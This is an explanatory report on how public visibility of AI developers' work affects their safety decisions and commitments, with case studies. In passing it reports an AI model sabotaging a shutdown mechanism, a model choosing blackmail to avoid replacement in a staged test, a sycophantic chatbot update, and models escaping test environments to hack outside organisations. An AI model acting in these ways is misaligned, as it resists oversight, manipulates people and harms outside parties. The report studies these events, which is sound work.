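# How public visibility of AI development affects developers' safety decisions and international commitments

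## How outsiders learn what AI developers are doing

Frontier AI developers, or labs, are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI that train the most capable AI models. They do most of their work in private. Public visibility is how much outsiders can learn about a developer's models, tests, accidents and plans. It matters for safety because a developer may make different decisions if it expects outsiders to learn of them, and because nobody can rely on a developer's promise to be careful without a way to check whether it keeps that promise.

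An exposure occurs when a fact about a developer becomes known outside it. An exposure is a disclosure if the developer chooses it or the law requires it, and a leak if an insider releases the fact without the developer's permission. Facts become known in four ways: developers publish them, developers report them because the law requires it, employees reveal them, or outsiders find them. These routes differ in what they show, how long the information takes to come out, and who can edit it beforehand.

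### Company publications

Developers publish safety information mainly in system cards and safety frameworks. A system card describes one model's tests, risks and safeguards. A safety framework is a standing policy in which a developer names the capabilities it would treat as dangerous, commits to testing for them and states what it will do if a model has them. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

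Developers usually publish a system card with the model, after they have decided to release it, but sometimes they publish it later or not at all. *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Google published the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after the model, and that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a card because it did not consider it a "frontier" model. Anthropic, however, published test results for its Mythos model, including a sharp improvement in hacking ability, before it released the model (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, 2026).

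Developers control the text of their safety frameworks and can rewrite it after publication. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected every retrievable public version of twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. For 64% of the material changes, someone who read only the developer's own account of the revision would not learn both that the specific commitment had changed and in which direction. In about half of those cases, the account at least named the type of commitment involved. It did not mention the other half at all, and these made up 30% of all material changes. Three quarters of the material changes weakened or removed a commitment, and developers left weakenings unannounced more often than strengthenings (70% against 52%).

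These figures call for some caution because Zhu designed the coding scheme himself, a Claude model from Anthropic did the first round of coding, and no second person coded the material independently. Practice also varies widely between companies. Anthropic has published a marked-up comparison with every recent revision of its policy, while xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. Still, nine times a developer replaced a file with altered text under the same web address or version label, and a reader who had not saved the old copy would have had no reason to suspect a change.

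### Reports that the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), large developers must publish a safety framework, publish a transparency report before deploying a new frontier model, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

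The state therefore learns of incidents fairly quickly, but the public does not, because incident reports are exempt from public-records law and the office will publish only anonymised information once a year (Skadden, *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*, 2025). Developers can also redact their published reports to protect trade secrets or security. According to ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence*, a system card can satisfy the duty to publish a transparency report, so in practice the required document and the voluntary one may be the same. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, found no mechanism for independent verification in California's law or in New York's similar RAISE Act. In both states the regulator receives the developer's summary of its risks but not the underlying test data.

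Some events fall outside the duties. California's law did not cover the break-in by an OpenAI model in the summer of 2026, as Pho reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). A legal duty to publish also doesn't guarantee that developers will do so. European law requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, but Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, could find none from OpenAI, Google or xAI as of March 2026. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had committed to, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (2026). The allegation is not a finding by a court or regulator, but it illustrates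 how a publication duty lets outsiders notice when a required document is missing.

### Leaks and employees' public statements

Employees can reveal what a company would never publish, such as what managers knew, who objected, and which plans they dropped and why. A leak may come while a decision is still open or years afterwards, depending on when one person decides to act. The developer cannot edit what leaks, but the insider chooses which documents to hand over and the journalist chooses which lines to quote, so outsiders usually get a fragment that they cannot check against the full record. The law affects how many people take the risk. California forbids developers to retaliate against covered employees who disclose information about catastrophic risks, but Kwon and Casper found no such protection in New York's act.

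Companies approve much of what their employees say in public. Kwon and Casper rely heavily on remarks by chief executives to describe how developers use their own models, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic on AI writing roughly 90% of the company's internal code and Sam Altman of OpenAI on his goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Such remarks can come long before any formal report, but they don't include a method, and the speakers have products to sell.

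### Discovery by outsiders

Once a model is on the market, people can examine it without asking its developer. Users complain, academics test it, journalists investigate it and competitors study it. In May 2025 Palisade Research, a firm that studies dangerous AI capabilities, announced that OpenAI's o3 model had sabotaged a mechanism meant to shut it down, even when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. Outsiders also monitor companies' documents. The Midas Project logs edits to AI companies' policies, including edits the companies did not announce.

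Outsiders sometimes learn of a problem with an AI model because it affects them directly. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* describes how an OpenAI model escaped a test environment in the summer of 2026 and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and how Claude models got into the systems of three outside organisations. A victim can see the damage in its own records, but it depends on the developer to learn what instructions the model was following and which safeguards failed.

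Developers have the least control over what outsiders discover for themselves, but this route is also the slowest to reveal harms, because something has to go wrong first. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026). More people used AI in 2025, so the rise may reflect wider use and more diligent reporting as much as worse behaviour. Outsiders who want to test a model before its release need the developer's consent. Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute in September 2026, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

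### How social media speeds and selects the news

A researcher can publish a finding on X without waiting for an editor or a journal. In May 2025, OpenAI opened a web page to show how it tests its models, and within days a post by Palisade Research about OpenAI's o3 model undercut the effort.

News that spreads quickly is also selective. That same month, Anthropic released a 120-page system card for Claude Opus 4. In one test, staff placed the model in a fictional company and gave it emails implying that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. The testers designed the scenario to leave the model a choice between accepting replacement and using manipulation, and it frequently chose blackmail. Goldman described the headlines that followed about a model that "will scheme", and posts attacking Anthropic for a separate test in which the model had reported its user to the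 authorities. The stricter safeguards Anthropic launched with the model got less attention. Someone reading the story on a phone could easily have missed that the company, the emails and the engineer were all invented.

Goldman feared that the backlash would lead other developers to publish less. The worry is plausible, but it comes from one columnist, who offered no data to support it. Still, a developer deciding what to put in a system card has to consider that readers may see only its most alarming paragraph.

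### What normally stays hidden

Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model in its own work, before or without public release. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out that a developer may use a model only internally for its whole lifetime. Staff may work with versions that refuse no request, and may let them read private code or launch training runs. Kwon and Casper argue that internal use produces none of the signals that a product does, since it has no customers, reviewers or release date, and that information comes out only when the company chooses. The intrusions of 2026 were an exception, because the models reached other people's computers. Outsiders have no such evidence of an internal failure that harms nobody outside the company.

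Developers have reasons, some of them legitimate, for not disclosing how they use their models internally. According to Charnock and colleagues, these details could reveal a new training run to competitors well before the model's release, attract criticism of how little humans supervise the models, or help an attacker bypass the safeguards. If rivals learned that one company had moved much of its computing power to internal research, they might do the same.

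The design of released models is often secret too. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), published by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, gave Amazon, Google, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI no points for basic information about their models, such as size and architecture. Outsiders also cannot count the incidents that a developer notices and keeps to itself. After the events of summer 2026, OpenAI asked California to require monitoring for serious incidents while models are still in training or under evaluation.

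### The Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the closest thing to a regular measurement of how open AI companies are. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), its third and latest edition, published in December 2025, scores companies on 100 indicators. Each indicator is a specific thing a company might disclose, such as the computing power behind the final training run, the risks it tested for, or the number of people using its products. A company's score is the number of indicators it satisfies. Wan, Klyman and colleagues asked 23 companies to submit reports on their own practices and scored 13, compiling the information by hand for six of them.

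The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index gave AI developers an average score of about 41 out of 100, compared with 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. From 2024 to 2025, Meta's score fell by 29 points, OpenAI's by 14, Google's by 6 and Anthropic's by 5.

The drop may exaggerate the decline in openness, because in 2025 the team replaced many of the indicators, made several of them stricter and added companies it had never scored before. Part of the earlier rise also came from the scoring process, since in 2024 companies disclosed new information in the reports they wrote for the Index. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%, which also suggests a decline, although the team had approached a wider group. It is safer to conclude that openness was low in 2025 and had stopped improving than that it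 fell by 17 points.

The Index is an imprecise guide to safety. Energy use and data licensing count for as much as dangerous capabilities, and only about ten of the 100 indicators deal directly with a model's risks and the measures against them. The Index also records whether a company disclosed something without establishing whether the disclosure was true. Its most useful result here may be that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a humiliating rank but gain little from a high one.

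### Who can react

Exposure changes nothing unless somebody acts on it. Seven audiences have some means of doing so:

- Staff can object, refuse work, resign or leak.
- Customers can take their business elsewhere or write safety terms into contracts.
- Investors can withhold money or press the board.
- Voters can punish or reward politicians for how they handle AI.
- Regulators can investigate and, in California, seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.
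- Rivals can copy a safeguard, advertise a better one, or speed up.
- Foreign governments can restrict a product, expand their own programmes or open negotiations.

Which outsiders learn what a developer is doing depends on how the information gets out. A confidential incident report reaches a regulator but not customers, while a viral post reaches voters and foreign ministries on the same afternoon, usually with less detail than the regulator has.

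These audiences might influence a developer's safety decisions, which are its choices about whether to delay, restrict, test, pause or safeguard a model. They may also want a credible commitment, which is a promise that others can believe because breaking it would leave its maker worse off than keeping it. Visibility affects credibility because a developer that can drop a commitment unnoticed risks no damage to its reputation, so outsiders have little reason to believe the commitment. Charnock and colleagues similarly argue for disclosure because it leaves a record against which people can check what a company later claims and does.

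Public visibility could improve safety through three effects, any of which may fail to occur. First, exposure has to create pressure, which requires an audience with power to notice what was exposed, understand it and care. Second, that pressure has to change safety decisions, even where competitors stand to gain if a developer delays. Third, visibility has to make promises between firms or states more believable, which depends on whether the others can detect and penalize a breach.

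## How exposure changes a developer's reasons to act

A developer that expects outsiders to learn what it does has to weigh how they will react. This can give it a reason to adopt a safety measure, but also a reason to keep its work secret. A simple cost comparison, using illustrative numbers that do not come from any study, shows when each happens.

### A simple cost comparison

Suppose a developer is considering a safety measure, such as a month of extra tests before it releases a model. The measure costs C, which covers staff time, lost sales and ground lost to rivals. If the developer goes without the measure, it faces an expected accident loss of H, which is the chance of an accident multiplied by what the accident would cost the developer. There is also a chance q that outsiders find out that it skipped the measure, in which case it loses L through fines, departing customers, resignations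 and so on. A developer that considers only its own costs will take the measure if

C < H + qL

Suppose a safety measure costs C = 40, skipping it costs the developer H = 15 even without exposure, and exposure adds a loss of L = 100, all in the same unit of money. If the chance of exposure is 0.2, skipping the measure has an expected cost of 15 + 20 = 35, which is less than 40, so the developer skips it. If the chance is 0.4, the expected cost is 15 + 40 = 55, and the measure is cheaper. The two options cost the same when the chance of exposure is q = (C − H)/L = 0.25.

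More visibility may not lead to more safety, because the developer can also spend K on hiding what it does, which lowers the chance of exposure from q to q'. It might tell fewer employees, keep worrying results out of writing, or avoid running a test whose result it would have to publish. Going without the measure and hiding the fact costs H + K + q'L. If spending K = 10 lowers the chance of exposure to q' = 0.1, the total is 15 + 10 + 10 = 35, and the developer again goes without the measure.

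| What the developer does | Cost if q = 0.2 | Cost if q = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the safety measure | 40 | 40 |
| Goes without it openly | 35 | 55 |
| Goes without it and hides the fact | 35 | 35 |

When q is 0.2, the developer gains nothing by hiding, because it spends 10 to avoid an expected loss of 10. If q rises to 0.4, hiding saves it 20 compared with open inaction. Making exposure more likely therefore also gives the developer a stronger reason to hide, and safety does not improve if hiding stays cheap.

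Governments can respond by making concealment harder. With the other numbers unchanged, the safety measure becomes the cheapest option once K exceeds 15 or q' exceeds 0.15. Whistleblower protection and outside audits both raise q', the chance that a hidden fact comes out anyway. A government can also punish concealment separately. If a developer loses 160 instead of 100 when outsiders discover a cover-up, hiding costs 15 + 10 + 16 = 41, slightly more than the safety measure. Raising L, the penalty for every kind of exposure, above 150 would also work, but it would increase the amount a developer would pay to keep quiet.

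The comparison is incomplete because H includes only the losses that fall on the developer, and an AI accident could do most of its damage to other people. The example also assumes that the safety measure removes the whole risk, which few measures do. It assumes that outsiders punish a lack of caution, though they sometimes punish caution. Nobody knows the real values of q and L for an AI developer, and they probably differ a lot between a chatbot with millions of users and a model that only staff can see.

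### Evidence from pollution, restaurants and surgery

Economists have studied what happened in other industries when governments required companies to disclose hidden information. Since 1987 the Toxics Release Inventory, a US federal programme, has required industrial plants to publicly report their releases of toxic chemicals. It does not require them to release less, so any effect must come from how people react to the figures.

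In *Information As Regulation*, Konar and Cohen (1997) identified the firms whose share prices fell most on the day the figures became public, and found that these firms later cut their emissions more than others in the same industry. The cost comparison predicts this if a larger L gives a firm more reason to act. But these firms may have had unusually high emissions, and so more that they could cut cheaply, or regulators may already have been pressing them. Bui noted in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* that research on the inventory consisted mainly of studies of stock returns. Stock returns alone don't show whether publication made a plant pollute less, because a fall in a share price shows only that investors disliked the news.

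House buyers reacted too, although earlier research had suggested that households ignored the inventory. In 1998 the government added fossil-fuel power plants and several other industries to it, and *Toxic Assets* found that median house prices in the affected areas fell by 2–3%. But that loss fell on homeowners, and disclosure can change a firm's decision only if the firm bears at least part of the loss.

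The best-known case of disclosure began in November 1997, when a Los Angeles television station used hidden cameras to film dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county's supervisors voted unanimously to make restaurants display a hygiene grade in the window. Inspectors had visited restaurants for years, but customers could now see the results.

Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, combined records of every restaurant inspection in the county from 1996 to 1998, the quarterly revenue of individual restaurants, and hospital admissions across California. Before grading began, a restaurant's revenue did not depend on its hygiene score. Afterward, restaurants with an A earned about 5% more than restaurants with a B. The grades also raised inspection scores by about 5%. Inspectors might have become more lenient, so Jin and Leslie checked the hospital records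 and estimated that the grades had cut admissions for foodborne illness by 20%.

The hospital result became the standard example of disclosure that works. Nearly 30 jurisdictions adopted restaurant grading after the study came out, and the result came up in 61% of the policy debates identified in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019). But when the paper extended the hospital data to cover 1983–2009 and added records of reported illnesses, the result did not hold up. A large salmonella outbreak, mainly from contaminated eggs, had hit Southern California a few years before the grades, and cases were already falling when grading began. Jin and Leslie had compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, but Northern California had largely escaped the outbreak, so Los Angeles's recovery looked like an effect of the grades.

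In 1998, the salmonella rate fell by 41% in Orange County, which borders Los Angeles and did not grade its restaurants, and by 20% in Los Angeles. Ho and colleagues also ran a placebo test, in which they applied the original statistical model to the other Southern California counties as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998. The model estimated about the same reduction for them as for Los Angeles. When they added a term that the original model had left out, the effect disappeared.

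In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that admissions had fallen in Los Angeles relative to the rest of California, but accepted that the difference was insignificant when they compared Los Angeles only with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the grades might also have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties. That could explain part of the fall in 1998, but not why salmonella rates in both Los Angeles and Orange County dropped by about a fifth between 1994 and 1997, before any restaurant had a grade.

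Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the other two findings, so the evidence still suggests that customers responded to the grades and that restaurants scored better. It does not establish that fewer people fell ill. The scores may not have meant much either. Ho's earlier study, *Fudging the Nudge*, used more than 700,000 inspections from ten jurisdictions and concluded that New York's inspectors differed too much from one another for the grades to be reliable.

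How a government presents information also affects the response. In a project with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco, *Digitizing Disclosure* found that posting hygiene scores on Yelp reduced customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to other restaurants. A prominent warning on the worst restaurants' pages cut these intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that received a warning were less likely to get a second one. A fact in a 120-page system card may have little effect on customers even though it is public.

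Report cards on heart surgery show how disclosure can do harm. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing how patients fared under particular doctors and hospitals. A surgeon can improve such a record by operating better, or by turning away the patients who are most likely to die. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2002) found evidence, in national data on mostly elderly Medicare patients, that doctors and hospitals did select their patients. The report cards also had a benefit. More of the sicker patients went to teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped for difficult cases, according to NBER's *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients*. On balance, though, the report cards led to more treatment and worse health, particularly for sicker patients, and Dranove and colleagues concluded that they had reduced welfare, at least in the short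 run.

An AI developer could improve its published record in a similar way, by choosing easier tests or dropping the ones that produce alarming headlines. This is an analogy, and nobody has measured how often developers do this. The three programmes also differ from most exposure of AI developers because they published comparable figures for many firms at regular intervals, so firms knew in advance what the public would see. Their results are therefore more relevant to a well-designed reporting law than to a scandal.

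### Judging whether exposure caused a decision

Researchers who study a scandal at one AI company have no Orange County to compare it with. They can't observe what the company would have done if nobody had found out, but four questions help to separate a real effect from a coincidence or a gesture:

- Did the decision follow the exposure? A developer may have made up its mind earlier, or may have reacted to its own monitoring.
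- Did it cost the developer something? Deleting an embarrassing sentence from a rulebook costs much less than withdrawing a feature that people pay for.
- Did it last? A company can announce a restriction while reporters are calling and relax it when they stop, or never enforce it properly.
- Did disclosure shrink afterwards? If the company responded by publishing less, outsiders may have won one safety decision and lost the means of noticing the next problem.

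The evidence that exposure improved safety is strongest when the developer then made a decision that required a sacrifice, kept it in force, and left outsiders knowing at least as much as before. The four cases below all involve public outcry over a product on the market, and none fully meets this standard.

### Users' complaints about ChatGPT

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it much more sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports that the model had supported outright delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on April 27 and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

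Before the launch, some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). But the automated tests looked good, and so did an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small share of users given the new version with those of other users. OpenAI decided to launch the model, then reversed the decision after three days of general use.

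The rollback followed the outcry, but OpenAI says it was also watching internal signals, so it might have acted without any press attention. Rolling back was fairly easy because the old version was ready and restoring it took about 24 hours, although OpenAI gave up an update that its test users had liked. The company also promised that from then on it would treat problems in areas such as deception and personality as reasons to block a launch, add tests for sycophancy, and announce even subtle updates. Outsiders can check whether OpenAI announces its updates, but they can't see whether it ever holds back a model because a few testers are uneasy.

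OpenAI disclosed more about this episode after its first explanation, which the AI blogger Willison (2025) called "relatively thin". Three days after that first post, it published a much longer one describing how it trains and approves updates, which Willison compared to a good engineering report on a system outage. Criticism of the first post may have helped to produce a better one. OpenAI also had little reason to hide the problem, since everyone could already see it, and candour made the company look responsible.

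Public pressure may not always favour safety. According to OpenAI's explanation, the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thought had probably made the model more agreeable. Complaints from other users later helped to remove the flattery.

A few months later, users pressed OpenAI in the opposite direction. OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many people found the new model cold. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose writer said GPT-4o had helped with anxiety and depression. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced GPT-4o's return that Sunday. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) describes how complaints quickly filled Altman's online question session about the launch. VentureBeat reported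 that Altman also hinted at a "warmer" personality for GPT-5.

OpenAI's decision to bring back GPT-4o was even more clearly a response to exposure, since Altman admitted that the company had underestimated how much people valued the old model, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*. OpenAI had to keep another model running, but it could have lost paying customers if it had refused. Altman promised plenty of notice before any later removal, but he did not commit to keeping the model. He also said that ChatGPT would begin to show which model was answering, a small gain in disclosure.

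The reversal's effect on safety is less clear. In May, OpenAI had named emotional over-reliance on ChatGPT as a safety concern, and in August it restored GPT-4o to users who were complaining partly because they had come to rely on it. But OpenAI had not presented the removal as a safety measure, and removing the model abruptly could also hurt people who depended on it. The episode is good evidence that outcry can change a developer's decision within days, but it gives less support to the claim that the reversal made ChatGPT more dangerous.

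Suppose the safety measure in the earlier example also annoys users, costing the developer a further 20 in cancelled subscriptions. The measure now costs 60, while going without it costs 55, even at the higher chance of exposure. Users immediately notice many precautions, such as a refusal or a colder tone, but they rarely notice the accidents that precautions prevent. User complaints may therefore discourage caution more often than the earlier comparison suggests.

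### Meta's chatbot rules and Grok's image editing

In August 2025 Reuters reported on a leaked document of more than 200 pages that set out what Meta's chatbots could say. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it. According to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, the document allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and to produce false medical information. Meta confirmed the document was real and said it had removed the passages on flirting and romantic role-play with children after Reuters sent it questions.

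Meta therefore acted before the public knew about the rules, because it expected the public to know soon. The Wall Street Journal had already reported that Meta's chatbots flirted with teenagers, and the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey had sent Meta a letter about its AI chatbots in September 2023, yet the permissive passages were still in the rules when Reuters asked about them. This strengthens the case that the prospect of the rules becoming public affected Meta's decision. A company can call a chatbot's bad behaviour a malfunction, but that excuse is hard to use once journalists have a written rule with named departments behind it.

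The change required little of Meta. It deleted some passages, which its spokesman called erroneous and inconsistent with its policies, and left unchanged others that Reuters had flagged. He also admitted that Meta had enforced its policies inconsistently, so improving the rules did not guarantee that its chatbots would behave better. Some of the evidence on whether the change lasted comes from another leak. Fox News later described internal guidelines that told contractors how to train Meta's chatbot to reject requests involving child sexual exploitation, which suggests that the stricter policy remained in Meta's written rules.

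Meta declined to give Reuters the updated document, so outsiders could read the bad version of the rules but had to rely on the company's account of the corrected one. This was not exactly a reduction in disclosure, because Meta had never meant to publish the original. Willison said that such documents are among the best descriptions of how AI systems can be expected to behave, and that it was frustrating, though understandable, that Meta had kept this one confidential.

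The response was slower and more grudging in the case of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could ask Grok to undress real people in photographs. Nolan (2026) reports that researchers found it was producing thousands of non-consensual sexualised images per hour. The victims included children, and *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

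Outcry alone didn't change X's behavior at first. Its representatives dismissed the criticism as "lies of outdated media," and Musk responded to public figures' concerns with laughing emojis (UNN, *European Commission and UK demand explanations from X over AI-generated sexualized images*). The response changed as governments became involved. On January 5, 2026, Ofcom, the British media and online safety regulator, contacted X and gave it until January 9 to explain itself. xAI limited image generation to paying subscribers on the day of the deadline, and Ofcom opened a formal investigation on January 12. On January 14, after some governments had issued warnings or bans, X said that Grok would no longer edit photos to show real people in revealing clothing in places where this was illegal (Kurtenbach, 2026, *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*).

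Both restrictions were limited. A paywall reduces the number of people who can make abusive images, but those who still can are paying customers. The later restriction applied only where the law already prohibited the images, so X gave up little that it could legally offer. That restriction also failed early tests. TechSpot reported The Verge's finding that people in Britain could still undress images of real women, even with free accounts.

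The potential loss was large. *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) explains that Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases can ask a court to have internet providers block the service. But a company that expects investigators to take a year or more will discount the penalty accordingly. The European Commission's own investigation was still open in December 2026, according to Vergnolle, who argues that Europe needs to enforce its existing rules before adding new ones.

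The case also shows how a legal duty to disclose can fail. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their own services. X had produced three annual reports under the Act, and Vergnolle found that none of them mentioned Grok as a potential risk. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The reports gave readers no warning of what Grok's users could do, and the public found out from the images themselves.

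### Why outcry reaches products first

All four cases concern a product that ordinary people could use. A user who sees a chatbot flatter somebody's delusion can post a screenshot within a minute, and no employee has to risk a job to reveal the problem. The chance of exposure for such behaviour is close to 1, and customers can punish the developer directly by leaving. Internal deployment has no customers to complain or leave, so both q and L are lower, even if the accident the developer is risking would be far worse.

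Even in the product cases, outsiders learned about the internal decisions late and by luck. People knew about the testers' doubts over GPT-4o only because OpenAI chose to mention them a week after the launch. Meta's rules came out through a leak. According to internal documents described in press reports that Vergnolle cites, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot was heading for more than 80 million monthly users. Outsiders could not protest the team's size while it was still the reason safeguards were missing.

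This gap may also affect where developers direct their effort. A company with few safety staff has a commercial reason to prioritize tone, refusals and sexual content, which its users will notice, over supervising models that only its engineers see. The product cases cannot show whether this happens, since none involves internal deployment. The developer's own employees are best placed to know because they can see both kinds of work, but they have more to lose by speaking than a customer does.

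## Leaks, resignations and dismissals

Employees see work that customers and regulators don't. Before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees reportedly warned OpenAI executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) covers a letter in which members of Congress described the exchange, citing The New York Times.

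AI researchers are also hard to replace, and an unhappy one can join a rival. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, argues that AI companies respond to criticism partly because they fear their staff will decide they are "the bad guys", making it harder to keep and hire people. In the earlier comparison, employees who speak out raise q, the chance of exposure, and employees who leave raise L, the loss that follows exposure. But developers also have power over their staff through pay, shares, confidentiality agreements and the threat of dismissal.

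### OpenAI's disputes with staff in 2024

In April 2024 OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. What they had allegedly leaked was unclear, according to Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. The Free Press Journal later reported that Aschenbrenner, who had worked on controlling future superintelligent systems, said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

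The next month the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Within about a week OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from them. Sam Altman said that the company was already revising its exit papers, so the story may only have sped up the change. Even so, OpenAI gave up a legal means of discouraging criticism from people who knew its secrets, and outsiders could expect to learn more. The decision concerned employment contracts and didn't directly make any model safer.

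In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter known as "right to warn". They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns about risks, although Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that they offered few details. They asked companies for an anonymous channel to the board and regulators, and for a promise not to punish staff who went public after other routes had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law was not enough because it focuses on illegal acts, and no law yet covered many of the risks that worried them.

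In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the letter, told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research on the risks of highly capable AI. He also said that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what researchers could publish. OpenAI didn't respond to Fortune's request for comment.

### The pacing letter and Jacob Coxon's resignation

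In July 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter calling for an international effort to slow AI development so that safety research could catch up. Jasmine Wang, a safety researcher at OpenAI, had coined the word "pacing" for this idea, according to a later letter described in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Signing with a thousand others is safer than speaking alone, because no company could easily dismiss so many of the people it depends on.

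In September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, publicly resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading labs of "gambling with our lives", The Standard reported. Days before, a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, about the Hugging Face attack had alarmed him, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation reprinted by Hindustan Times. His accusation was more a judgement than a disclosure of hidden facts, but it was harder to dismiss as publicity because he had given up his job.

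After the resignation, both Dario Amodei and Altman endorsed a slower pace. On September 12, Altman also said OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access. The timing suggests that pressure from staff mattered, but METR's report and a series of other incidents came in the same weeks, so nobody can tell how much Coxon added. Endorsing a slower pace also requires little sacrifice from a company until it slows down.

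Anthropic and OpenAI both took steps to keep a more demanding promise, to give evaluators access. In October, Anthropic announced a deal to give METR staff "employee-like access", and OpenAI described a pilot with METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. Outsiders seemed likely to learn more than before, although OpenAI had redacted some of what METR could share.

### OpenAI fires three safety researchers

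On October 1 OpenAI fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Wang. For a few weeks before that, its staff could apparently criticise it in public without much risk. On September 10 Balesni, a safety researcher, posted that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. The next day Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy to be allowed to say so.

The three had campaigned inside the company over how it designs its models. Many AI models write out their reasoning in a chain of thought, which people can read for signs of deception or rule-breaking. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper arguing that developers should preserve this way to monitor models, and Wang was a co-author. A model that did more of its thinking internally might be more capable but would be harder to supervise.

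In the summer of 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, wrote a proposal asking companies not to adopt such designs. Balesni shared it in an OpenAI discussion channel whose members included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August Balesni and several colleagues had written a similar proposal. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He says that after OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it, he sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

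Korbak dealt with Greenblatt for another reason. OpenAI had allowed METR to make a limited inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, with Korbak as the technical contact, and METR hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help interpret the records. Korbak says the two communicated through OpenAI's internal messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On September 1 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's new Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. Pachocki called the report "confused". Within weeks OpenAI told staff that it was investigating a leak. Its security team called in several employees, including Balesni, Korbak and Wang, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones.

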